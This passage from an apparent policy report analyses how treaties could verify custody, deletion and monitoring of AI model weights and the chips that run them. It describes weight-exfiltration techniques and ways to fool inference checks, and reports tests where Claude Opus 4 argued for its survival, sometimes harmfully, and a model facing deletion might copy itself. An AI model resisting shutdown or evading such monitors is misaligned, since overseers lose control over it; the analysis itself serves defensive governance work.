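The middle option could give the remaining members time to train an equivalent model before the deposit is returned. If the other parties suspended the cap for a remaining member with 100,000 H100s, that member could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months.

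*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines escrow as a way for the United States to show that it won't use advanced AI to threaten other countries' survival. The United States would hand over something valuable and lose it if it broke its word. Patell and Guest find that a country could wait to break its word until it got the deposit back, that nobody knows how large the deposit would need to be, and that a country made powerful by AI could take the deposit back by force. They suggest keeping American chips abroad indefinitely while letting the United States use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them.

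Pledging chips works because a country that loses them has fewer chips, but weights make a poor pledge. The custodian can't tell whether the owner has kept a secret copy, and an owner with a copy loses nothing if the custodian destroys the deposit.

If unlocking each model requires key shares from both the United States and China, and China leaves with its share, the American model stays locked too. Before anyone leaves, members would have to set up a rule for replacing a departed member's share, because a country that has left would have no reason to help. MIRI's draft would require a departing country to give up or disable its larger clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, but it doesn't cover the checkpoints that country had handed over.

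### Precedents from uranium and software

In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that governments hand over part of their fissile material to an international agency to store and protect, an arrangement close to an international vault. But the IAEA, founded four years later, became mainly an inspector and promoter of civilian nuclear power, and the nuclear powers kept their stockpiles.

A smaller version exists. The IAEA owns a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a member whose supply of reactor fuel fails for political reasons. The reserve gives countries one less reason to build their own enrichment plants. It works partly because the IAEA can weigh and sample the uranium, and the same uranium can't be in two places. The fuel also can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, whereas a deposited frontier model is ready to run.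 *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", and the comparison applies to any weights once a copy has left its owner's control.

A company that depends on another firm's software may ask that firm to place the source code in escrow with an agent, who releases it if the firm goes bankrupt. The agent can open the deposit to check that the copy is good, which is all the customer needs to know. With model weights, a treaty partner also needs to know that no other copy exists, and the agent cannot learn that from the deposit.

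Governments could test fairly cheaply whether custody would work for new models. They would split the key between them and train a small model under model locking on devices that both blocs had helped to build. Specialists from each bloc would then take physical possession of some devices and have a year to extract the weights from any one of them. If anyone succeeded, the design could at best warn of theft, not prevent it. The test would matter little for models that companies have already trained, because it couldn't show whether an owner had kept a copy.

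## Destroying weights and proving it

Governments that don't trust any form of custody could order holders to destroy a dangerous model instead. Convincing a rival that no copy survives is much harder than deleting the files. Barnett calls "the verifiable deletion of AI model weights" an unsolved problem, even for a developer that has deleted every copy.

### Why one surviving copy is enough

Training leaves behind copies and checkpoints, and testing teams, post-training teams and backup systems make more. If a model has 1,000 copies and an audit has a 99.9% chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance that none survives is only 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That calculation covers forgotten copies, but an employee could also deliberately keep one on a portable drive.

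The developer is also better placed than any outside thief to keep a copy. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how someone with physical access to a server can attach a device to the link between the main processor and an AI chip, then reconstruct the weights from the traffic. The attack doesn't involve the server's software, so software logs wouldn't record it. A foreign spy would have to get into the building, but the developer's technicians work there every day. Thirteen H100s have enough memory for a one-terabyte file, so a developer with 100,000 chips would need to tap only a small fraction of them.

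Most security measures protect a developer from outsiders. Verified deletion, which means proving to other parties that every copy is gone, has to work even if the developer, or possibly the government that protects it, tries to keep one.

### What a proof of secure erasure shows

Inspectors can prove that a particular device has been erased. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a method for small sensors that might be hiding malicious software. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, and the device has to send all of it back.

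If an inspector sends eight random bits, such as 10110010, to a device with eight bits of memory and then asks for them back, a device secretly keeping one bit of old data has room for only seven of the new ones. It has to guess the last, and it will be wrong half the time. A device that keeps *b* old bits has to guess *b* new ones, so its chance of passing is 1 in 2ᵇ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten hidden bits. A model's weights run to trillions of bits, so a device hiding even a tiny part of them would have no realistic chance of passing.

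Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik let the device return a short code computed from the random data. An ordinary hash would not be safe, because the device could update it as each piece arrived and then discard the piece. They therefore made the calculation depend on a key taken from the last bits of the transmission. The device can't start computing until everything has arrived, so it has to store it all. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, the transmission took about 59 seconds and the fastest version of the calculation took 28 seconds.

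The proof assumes that the inspector knows exactly how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device works alone. All three assumptions are doubtful in a data centre. Solid-state drives keep spare capacity that the computer can't normally address, and if a 15-terabyte drive reserves 7% of its space, the reserve could hold a one-terabyte model. An AI company or a government could easily alter the hardware. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device can trivially defeat most of these protocols if it can pass the work to another machine.

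Bursuc's team designed protocols that tolerate outside helpers by timing the device's replies, since a reply from a distant helper arrives late. These protocols give a weaker guarantee. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) gives an example in which such a protocol guarantees the erasure of only 90% of an eight-kilobyte memory. The researchers tested seven protocols on three small chips with at most 440 kilobytes of memory and found them practical on those chips. A terabyte is more than two million times larger than the largest memory they tested. They also distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent destruction, which must withstand a laboratory's attempts to recover the old data.

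Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) describe the nearest equivalent for AI chips in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. One of their tests makes a chip compute quickly on data that should be in its own memory. If a hidden model occupied some of that memory, the chip would have to fetch part of the data from elsewhere, over a link that is roughly 50 times slower on an H100. They present the result as an indicator and do not claim it would catch a determined cheat.

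Storage is the larger problem because a chip's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Filling 100 petabytes of drives with random data over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three months. Inspectors could instead watch the owner shred the drives, which is quicker, needs no cryptography, and prevents a forensic laboratory from recovering the data.

But if a developer first takes a copy elsewhere, inspectors who erase or shred every device on the premises will see the same thing they would see at an honest developer's site. A government that thought there was a 20% chance of a hidden copy should therefore still think so, even if the inspection finds no problems.

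### What a destroyed key shows

Encryption seems to make weights easier to destroy. If a developer keeps its weights only in encrypted form and destroys the single key, every encrypted copy becomes useless, including forgotten backups and stolen files. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format for encrypting weights in this way, but it leaves protecting the keys to a separate service that it assumes everyone can trust.

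A treaty would depend mostly on that assumption. A typical encryption key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which a person can write on a slip of paper as 64 characters. Limits on outgoing data could make stealing a terabyte take years, but they wouldn't stop the theft of 32 bytes. The developer would still have a file that it can't prove it has deleted, and that file would be much smaller.

Splitting the decryption key between rivals removes part of the problem of proving that weights were destroyed. If running the model requires shares from both the United States and China, either country can disable every encrypted copy by destroying its own share. It doesn't have to prove this to anyone or trust the other country to do the same. The method fails if anyone has copied the complete key or the unencrypted weights, and a company that trained a model in the usual way had the unencrypted weights from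 the start.

### Conditions for a credible deletion

A deletion would be credible if inspectors could account for the weights from their creation until long after the last known copy was gone. This would take four things, and only one is fully available for a model trained before an agreement.

| Condition | What it guards against | Models trained before an agreement | Models trained afterwards |
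|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that both sides trust, from the first training step | Copies made before protection began | Impossible | Possible in principle |
| Weights readable only inside that hardware | Copies made while the model is in use | Only from the day of transfer | Possible in principle |
| Complete logs of what leaves the site | Unnoticed transfers | Only from the day logging starts | Possible in principle |
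| Monitoring of inference after deletion | Use of a surviving copy on monitored chips | Possible | Possible |

The hardware doesn't exist yet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that sealed processor areas could in principle protect a model from its first training run through inference, but that protecting inference is easier. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a stronger protection, a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant device. The weights would be held in memory that can be written only once and has no route out. The experts behind the agenda ranked the module eighth among their top priorities. However, the design they describe in most detail only runs models, so someone would have to train the model elsewhere and could copy it before loading it.

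Logging is also weak on current chips. According to Monfared and colleagues, even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed record of its use, and whoever controls the server can reset or forge the chip's counters. Researchers have repeatedly broken the sealed areas in Intel and AMD processors, and have broken Nvidia's version at low cost.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes making records of a data centre's traffic hard to alter by tapping every wire that carries information in or out and storing a hash of everything that passes. An auditor could later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which a sealed facility would check without exposing the contents. A gateway would also remove signals hidden in the timing or formatting of the traffic. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about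 as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps would not detect a drive carried in someone's bag, so guards would still have to search people and equipment.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes certificates that form a chain of records a developer can add to but not rewrite. A verifier can use them to check which data went into a model and whether the developer made undeclared updates. Inspectors could use them to establish that the model marked for deletion came from the declared run, but the certificates don't show how many copies of the finished model exist.

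Companies could move an existing model into sealed hardware and log everything from then on. Destroying the model later would then prove that nobody had copied it since the move, which would be useful if its developer had guarded it well before. It would not rule out a copy that someone had made and kept before the move, the same gap that weakens custody. This is why Barnett wants inspectors to monitor what the developer of a dangerous model runs, even if the developer says it has deleted the model.

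### What governments would gain from proven destruction

Even if xAI could prove that it had destroyed every copy of Grok 4, it would still have the training code, the data and the engineers. With 100,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier, it could repeat the training run in about two months. The new weights would differ, but the model's abilities would probably be similar. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute threefold each year, training a similar model on the same chips would take about a week after two years.

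Destroying weights therefore has a lasting effect only if something else prevents retraining. MIRI's draft agreement would do this by banning the training run and monitoring the chips it needs. Destruction would still be needed to remove models trained before such a cap took effect. Without a cap, governments would be giving up a lot for a delay of a few months.

Destroying the data and code as well would lengthen the delay only slightly. Much of the training text is public, and engineers remember what worked. A company may also have kept billions of words of the old model's answers, which it could use to train a replacement by distillation. An order that covered only the weights would not require the company to delete those answers.

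Destroying weights has some value even without proof. If a company honestly deletes a model, a thief or dishonest employee can't steal it later, and a new chief executive or president can't decide to bring it back. A company that cheats can't sell access to a model it claims to have destroyed, and like the holder of any undeclared model, it can run the model only on small hidden clusters. These are good reasons for a government to delete its own dangerous models, but weaker reasons to believe that a rival has done so.

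### Objections to destruction

Destroying weights is unattractive to a party that complies, because it permanently loses the defensive and research uses that custody would preserve, while a party that secretly keeps a copy gives up little. Investigators would also be unable to rerun a model that had caused harm to find out why it behaved as it did.

Some developers have promised to keep weights rather than destroy them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, repeats the pledge. Anthropic gave four reasons: some users value particular models, researchers can learn from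 comparing old models with new ones, models might conceivably have morally relevant interests, and a model facing replacement may behave dangerously.

Anthropic called the concern for models' welfare the most speculative of these. The fear of dangerous behaviour rests on tests in fictional scenarios, where Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when told that the company would take it offline and replace it, especially if the new model didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes turned to harmful ones when testers left it no other options. A real destruction order could create a similar situation. If the model had access to a company's systems, as many AI agents now do, it might try to copy itself. Officials could reduce the risk by cutting off that access before anyone announced the order.

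So far the promise has applied to ordinary retirements. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired that model on 5 January 2026, the first to go through its full retirement process. Storing an old model's weights offline takes little effort, and most retired models are probably too weak for a treaty to single out. If governments judged a recent model dangerous and a treaty required its destruction, Anthropic's promise would conflict with the treaty, although a law could override the promise. The promise doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints or experimental models that saw little use, so Anthropic could delete those without breaking it.

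In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company promised to preserve its models' weights only for its own lifetime, so the models might not survive its failure. He suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights if that happened. A treaty body should also worry about what happens to weights when a developer fails. If a developer went bankrupt, its weights would be among its most valuable assets, and creditors would want to sell them.

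Checking that a company has kept a model is also far easier than checking that it has deleted one. Anthropic can show that it still has Claude Opus 3 by running it, but a company that has promised to delete a model has no similar way to show that it did.

### The precedent of smallpox

Governments have faced a similar decision about stocks of the smallpox virus. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over. By the mid-1980s only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, officially held any, and the Moscow collection later moved to a laboratory in Siberia.

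WHO's experts recommended destroying these last stocks, and its member states planned to do so by the end of 1993. They postponed the date to 1995, then 1999, then 2002, and afterwards let the laboratories keep the virus without a firm deadline. Scientists wanted it for work on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. Governments also feared that someone else had kept a secret stock, in which case destroying their own would leave them less prepared. The fear had some basis, since Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that the Soviet Union had kept producing smallpox as a weapon during the 1980s, while it was one of the two official custodians.

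In July 2014 a scientist clearing out a storage room on a government research campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials labelled as smallpox virus. They dated from the 1950s, and two still contained live virus. For about three decades the United States had told the world that it kept the virus only in Atlanta. Nobody seems to have lied. The vials were missing from the records, as an old backup of a model could be. If governments had destroyed the official stocks in 1993, they would have wrongly believed that the virus was gone.

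Technology then weakened the case for destruction further. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. The work reportedly cost about $100,000. The genetic sequence of smallpox, published in the 1990s, has about 186,000 letters and would fit in a file of less than 50 kilobytes. Destroying the vials would therefore no longer put the virus out of reach.

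A destroyed model might be harder to rebuild than a destroyed virus. Rebuilding a virus from its published sequence takes a well-equipped laboratory and a few skilled people, whereas retraining a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and inspectors have some chance of noticing them. The political comparison is less encouraging. Governments have put off destroying smallpox virus for more than 30 years, even though it has almost no commercial use. A frontier model may earn billions of dollars a year, and its file is much easier to hide than a frozen vial.

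### A blind test of deletion

Researchers could test how well auditors can verify that a model has been deleted. A referee would have a developer train twenty small, harmless models. Before each training run, the referee would toss a coin in secret and tell the developer's team either to delete the model afterwards or to keep a hidden copy by any means it liked. Auditors would then search the site, read the logs, interview the staff and say whether a copy remained. If they were only guessing, they would be right about ten times and would have about a 2% chance of being right fifteen or more times.

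The researchers would need to run the test in an ordinary data centre and again with sealed hardware and taps on every wire. If the auditors did well only with these added controls, governments could start to rely on destruction for models trained under such conditions, though a state would hide its copies better than a test team. If the auditors did no better than chance in either setup, inspectors would have to keep guarding against a destroyed model as if it still existed.

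## Controlling the chips that could run escaped weights

Governments that can't prove a copy of escaped weights is gone can still try to keep its holder from running it by tracking chips, as they would under a training cap. But inspectors would have to find any cluster big enough to run the model, which can be hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the frontier training clusters they would need to find under a cap.

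### What fits on 16 chips

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the 16 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered hold 1,280 gigabytes. A one-terabyte model fits, with 280 gigabytes left for the working data of conversations in progress. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) gives prices that put such a cluster at about $800,000 including servers and networking, which many criminal groups could afford.

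The draft measures a cluster by its computing speed and ignores its memory, which widens the gap. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips compute slightly more slowly than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to store three copies of a one-terabyte model and still have memory left to run them. Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, therefore wants owners to register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory.

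Rahman designed this amendment to stop developers from spreading a covert training run over many small sites, and it should hinder them. It would cut the largest model that one unregistered site could train from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. A developer that cheated would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would pay about 50% more for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

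The amendment does much less against an escaped model, because running a model takes far less memory than training one. Training a model with 91 billion weights fills the 1,280 gigabytes, about 14 bytes per weight, since the chips must also store corrections and intermediate results. Running a model takes about one byte per weight, and half a byte can be enough. A cluster that can train a 91-billion-weight model can therefore run one with a trillion weights, and the proposed memory limit would allow that cluster.

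A limit that ruled this out would have to be much lower. At half a byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes and would run on seven H100s. Governments would then have to register the standard eight-chip server, which has 640 gigabytes and which Rahman's proposal deliberately exempts, along with research workstations and small cloud installations. The proposed limit would constrain only the very largest models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, needs 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each, but its users could still keep part of it in the server's ordinary memory, which is far slower, or split it between two clusters connected over the internet.

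### Running one copy and running thousands

Someone who can run a model can't necessarily do much with it. A trillion-weight model needs up to two trillion operations for each token, and 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, the cluster could process

16 × 10¹⁵ × 40% ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 3,200 tokens per second

This is the speed at which the model reads a prompt, whose tokens the chips can process all at once. Writing is slower because the model produces one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again at every step. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) puts reading at three to ten times the speed of writing, so the cluster would write 320 to 1,070 tokens per second. That is enough for 6 to 21 AI agents sharing the one copy in memory, each working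 at 50 tokens per second. The table applies the same estimate to larger stocks of chips.

| H100s | Who might have them | Tokens written per second | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The owner of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered | 320 to 1,070 | 6 to 21 |
| 750 | A Chinese company renting abroad without an American licence | 15,000 to 50,000 | 300 to 1,000 |
| 15,000 | Holders of the chips Plan A fails to trace, for every million in the world | 300,000 to 1 million | 6,000 to 20,000 |
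| 100,000 | The operator of a large AI data centre | 2 to 6.7 million | 40,000 to 130,000 |

These rough figures may be too low for many current models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. If a model used a twentieth of its weights per token, the same chips might serve up to twenty times as many agents, provided the chips had enough memory for all the conversations.

Some harms need little of this capacity. A person who wants help making a pathogen needs one long conversation. In the British AI Security Institute's tests, a long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network cost less than $100 in computing, and an unregistered cluster could run such attempts all day. A larger attack needs more capacity, but not a large data centre. By this estimate, the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July would have needed 500 to 1,800 H100s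 if each had worked at 50 tokens per second.

Automated AI research probably needs many more chips. Twenty agents working day and night would still be a small team compared with the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, and they would have no spare chips for testing their ideas. With 15,000 hidden chips, a government could run more agents than those companies have researchers, though every experiment would take chips away from the agents. Barnett's fear that a stolen model could speed up AI research through inference alone therefore applies mainly to hidden stocks of thousands of chips. It would also apply to small clusters if agents found improvements that needed little compute to test.

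### Checking customers and their work

A thief without chips has to rent them, so cloud providers are a natural place for a check. A provider can ask for proof of identity, look at where the money comes from, and refuse or report customers who want enough chips to run a frontier model but have no good explanation. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offering them remote access instead, which would bring more small clusters under such checks.

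Determined customers can get past identity checks. People in China's grey market for American models already pay others in poor countries to pass these checks. Identity checks also don't show the provider what a customer runs. One of the main uses of confidential computing is to hide a customer's work from the cloud company that owns the machine.

Barnett describes two ways to oversee what chips are used for. One is to look for prohibited uses, such as biological weapons development or AI research. The other is to let chips run only models that regulators have approved.

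Detecting prohibited uses requires reading the prompts and answers. A program inside a sealed processor could do this and report only whether it had found a violation, so no official would read ordinary conversations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of checker. Tests written in advance leak very little, but their designers must foresee how people will cheat. Human inspectors can follow up on what they find, but they remember any secrets they see. AI agents, if they become reliable enough, might follow up as people do and then have their memories wiped. All three would struggle to recognise AI research, because much of it looks like ordinary programming and a user can divide it into tasks that look harmless.

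An approved-model list removes the need to judge what people do with a model. Stolen weights wouldn't be on the list, so monitored chips wouldn't run them. But the software enforcing the list has to identify the model, and a hash matches only an exact copy, so every company that adapted an approved model would need another entry. Researchers who followed the rules would need permission for each new model, and someone with a private cluster could still ignore the list.

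A chip could enforce such a list or prove afterwards what it had run. Secure boot would let it start only with approved system software, which would hold a signing key that the operator couldn't read. Each time the chip ran a model, the software would hash the weights, input and output and sign the result as a certificate. Baker's team outlines a version in which the operator couldn't delete these certificates or run anything without producing one. A limited version is already available as open-source software.

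This kind of attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip. Baker's team cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. Manufacturers usually can't fix a flaw in the circuits of a chip they have already sold. Baker's team calculates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Repeating a sample of the work

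Inspectors who don't trust a data centre's chips can repeat some of its work on their own chips. If the operator claims that an approved model wrote an answer, they can give that model the same prompt and compare the answers. Rounding differences often make the two answers differ even when the operator is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different outputs.

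Karvonen's team found a way to allow for this. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software running it adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so an inspector who knows the seed can regenerate them. Suppose that the scores and random numbers for three possible words are these:

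| Word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| dog | 4.6 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| tax | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

The inspector expects "dog". If the data centre reported "cat", the gap between the two totals is 0.2, which rounding might explain. If it reported "tax", the gap is 3.0, which points to a different model or to tampering. The inspector averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest machines.

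In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. To imitate a dishonest operator, Karvonen's team compressed the models' weights to four bits, used the wrong seed or changed the amount of randomness. With 300 tokens of output, a batch from the compressed model looked more suspicious than an honest one more than 999 times in 1,000. Small changes were harder to detect when the operator and the inspector used different chips. In that case, the inspector had trouble noticing a slight increase in randomness with one 30-billion-weight model. A stolen frontier model passed off as an approved one should differ from the approved model far more than a compressed copy does.

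A second version of the method compares condensed records of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect compression. Unlike the first version, it lets an operator cheat by writing any text, running it through the approved model afterwards, and handing over the matching records.

Rechecking an answer takes less compute than generating it because the inspector already has the full text and can run it through the model in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this is three to five times faster than generation, so rechecking 1% of a data centre's output would take roughly a third of a percent of its inference capacity or less. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would give stronger assurance, but the fastest time they cite for a seven-billion-weight model is 2,646 seconds per token, so proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

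Rinberg and colleagues applied the same idea to preventing theft. They considered an attacker who controls the servers that run a model and hides the weights, piece by piece, in ordinary-looking replies to users. An attacker who can freely choose among about 130,000 tokens can hide 17 bits in each one. If the provider logs every prompt, reply and seed, and a separate server rechecks a random sample, a replaced token may expose the attacker. In most positions only one token would pass the check, so a cautious attacker can hide nothing there.

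For a 30-billion-weight model, the researchers limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the replies could otherwise carry. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. A thief who first compressed the file to a quarter of its size would still need about 50 days. The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its list of results, a hundredfold difference in the number of honest replies a security team would have to examine.

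The protection assumes that nobody has compromised the checking server, altered the logs or predicted the sample, and that the attacker can't reach the hardware or send signals through the timing of replies. A company defending itself against hackers might meet these conditions. Treaty inspectors would have to supply the logging and checking equipment themselves, because the government that controls the building might be the thief. The experiments only covered models with up to 30 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have. A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026), uses statistical tests whose error rates hold no matter how often someone checks the accumulating results, which suits a monitor that runs continuously.

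Inspectors can't find unlogged work by repeating the logged work. An operator could serve its customers with an approved model while running a stolen one on spare chips, so inspectors would also need to account for the chips' time. If 1% of the activity in a data centre with 100,000 H100s were unexplained, that would be equivalent to 1,000 chips, which could run about 400 to 1,300 agents by the earlier estimate.

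### The six layers and their readiness

Baker's team tried to cover both problems with six largely independent layers of verification, each meant to detect large violations by itself. They reviewed existing research and interviewed 18 experts but did not build or test any equipment. The last column of the table gives their view of whether a layer could also catch someone running a frontier model on a few chips, a problem they did not set out to solve.

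| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 | Small clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record and sign what they run | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing | Possibly |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Possibly |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted chips repeat some of the work | Unsolved technical problems; sensors and trusted clusters still to build | Unlikely |
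| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up; effectiveness unclear | Unlikely |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Precedents exist; effectiveness unclear | Unlikely |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Already in use; effectiveness unclear | Unlikely |

The layers that governments could set up soonest depend on people, but running one stolen model takes very few people. The technical layers that might reach small clusters are the least ready. Baker's team thought that cheats could probably circumvent all three technical layers until research made substantial progress. Funding was small for the task. Grants for tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips, one promising approach, totaled $4.1 million in 2024. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship at least 1.5 million H100s that year, and precise monitoring might need a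 sensor or tap for every chip.

Barnett and colleagues reached a similar judgement in 2025. They rated the readiness of data-centre monitoring as high, but that of monitoring through chips or software as low, meaning it lacked even working prototypes. More detailed designs have appeared in 2026, such as the wire taps from Cankaya's team and the memory tests from Monfared's.

Governments have done more to control chips than to control inference. Besides the November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports and let them report anonymously. The House had not passed it when Rahman wrote. Rahman would like a similar programme for unauthorised training, which requires many people to install and maintain equipment at many sites. Potential informants have much less to notice when someone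 runs a stolen model on a single rack.

### Models tied to particular chips

A developer could also try to make stolen weights useless on anyone else's hardware. It could encrypt the weights for specific chips, and it could scramble the model's calculations with a secret number stored in the chip, so that only that chip produces correct outputs. A thief would then have to copy the weights and also steal the chip or extract its secret number.

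Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of such hardware-specific models as low. The main difficulty, which custody also faces, is that a thief might copy the working weights while the model runs. A partly scrambled model might also recover much of its ability after a little further training. The technique would be most useful against leaks by outsiders who receive a file from the developer, such as the customer's employee who passed on Mistral's model. It can't help with weights that have already escaped in ordinary form.

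Barnett's team gives the same grade to models that resist further training, which would keep a thief from removing their refusals. Both measures help only if a developer applies them before the theft.

### Chips outside the count

No control on inference works at a cluster that inspectors don't know about. New chips could help reveal such clusters by proving their own location. A chip would answer a coded signal from a server at a known place, and since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Rahman notes that current hardware lacks this mechanism and that manufacturers can't add it to chips that don't already have suitable software built in. The untracked chips will remain usable for years.

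Another mechanism on Rahman's list would stop chips from exchanging data at high speed outside an approved group. If small buyers could get only groups of four H100s, each group would have 320 gigabytes of memory, too little for a trillion-weight model. But several groups could each hold different layers of the model, and they would only have to pass small amounts of data to one another for each token. An ordinary internet connection can carry that, so the restriction would slow inference but probably not prevent it.

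Dangerous models may also get smaller. Developers keep getting the same ability from fewer weights, and distillation can move much of a large model's skill into a small one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B takes up about 60 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, so it would fit on a single H100 or on three gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Rahman's memory limit counts only the high-bandwidth memory of specialised AI chips, so it would not apply to the gaming cards. If a model of that size became dangerous, an inspection system built around 16-chip clusters would miss nearly everyone who could run it. Open models have lately trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so governments might have little time to adjust.

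Barnett and colleagues mention limiting sales of personal computers and gaming hardware, or monitoring them, as the next step. They rate its readiness as low, and the political obstacles are at least as large as the technical ones. Baker's team left small-scale computing out of its main proposals partly because such measures would be intrusive, and suggested that the gap could be an advantage because it limits government overreach. They also warned that chips able to block forbidden work could be used as weapons, and wanted several parties to approve any order to disable the chips.

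### A leak to one state and a leak to everyone

How well chip controls can work depends partly on who has the weights. A Chinese intelligence service might steal an American model and keep it secret, or someone might post the same model on a public website.

| | One state has a copy | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of use | Thousands of chips, if the state can hide them or keep inspectors out | Mostly small private or rented clusters |
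| Harms to expect first | Faster AI research, espionage, military hacking | Crime, sabotage, help with weapons |
| Most useful controls | Chip counts, recomputation in declared data centres, threats of retaliation | Customer checks and approved-model lists at cloud providers |
| Chance of stopping further spread | Some, because the holder wants to keep its advantage | None |

The state is the greater danger for harms that need scale, and for the balance between the parties. But inspectors and diplomats can identify it, it has data centres to lose, and it has to keep the stolen model off every chip under inspection. Even so, its copy may not stay secret. If the copy had a 5% chance of leaking each year, it would have about a 40% chance of leaking within ten years.

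Publishing the weights gives no government an exclusive advantage, so it does less damage to a deal meant to preserve a balance. It does far more damage to a deal meant to keep dangerous abilities away from small groups, since nobody can threaten or negotiate with everyone who has downloaded the weights. An inspector who finds a secret American model on a Chinese server has proof of theft, but once the model is public, the same discovery would not show theft. Customer checks would still make it harder for amateurs to run a large published model, since most of them don't own 16 AI chips and would have to rent them.

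### Two experiments

Whether limits on inference can contain an escaped model depends on how much harm the model can do on a small cluster and how small a cluster inspectors can find. Researchers could study both questions without a treaty.

A government testing institute could give one frontier model the same tasks on 16, 160, 1,600 and 16,000 chips. The tasks would include attacks on simulated networks, harmless stand-ins for weapons planning, and improvements to the training of small models. If the model did nearly as much on 16 chips as on 16,000, governments would have to prevent such models from escaping, because no system for tracking chips would be detailed enough to contain them. If it achieved little with fewer than several thousand chips, the monitoring already needed to enforce a training cap would also contain most of the danger.

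In the second test, the operator of a large data centre could secretly run an unapproved model on 0.1%, 1% or 5% of its chips in randomly chosen weeks. Inspectors would try to identify those weeks using recomputation, network taps and power readings. The smallest share they could reliably detect, converted into the number of AI agents those chips could run, would show how much covert work a treaty would have to tolerate at declared sites. Inspectors would still need other ways to find undeclared sites.

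## Signatories with weaker security than the rest

Chip controls limit what a thief can do with stolen weights, but preventing the theft is better. In a treaty with several members, prevention depends on everyone who has a copy. If one developer guards a model at great expense while a partner in another country keeps the same weights on an ordinary server, a thief can steal them from the partner.

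### One weak holder among five

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. They had usually assumed that contributions to a shared good, such as flood protection, add up to a total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, also studied cases where only the smallest contribution counts:

protection = the smallest contribution anyone makes

Suppose five farmers each maintain a stretch of the same dyke. If four build their stretches three metres high and the fifth builds his only one metre high, a two-metre flood will ruin all five farms. Raising one of the three-metre stretches to four metres would not help.

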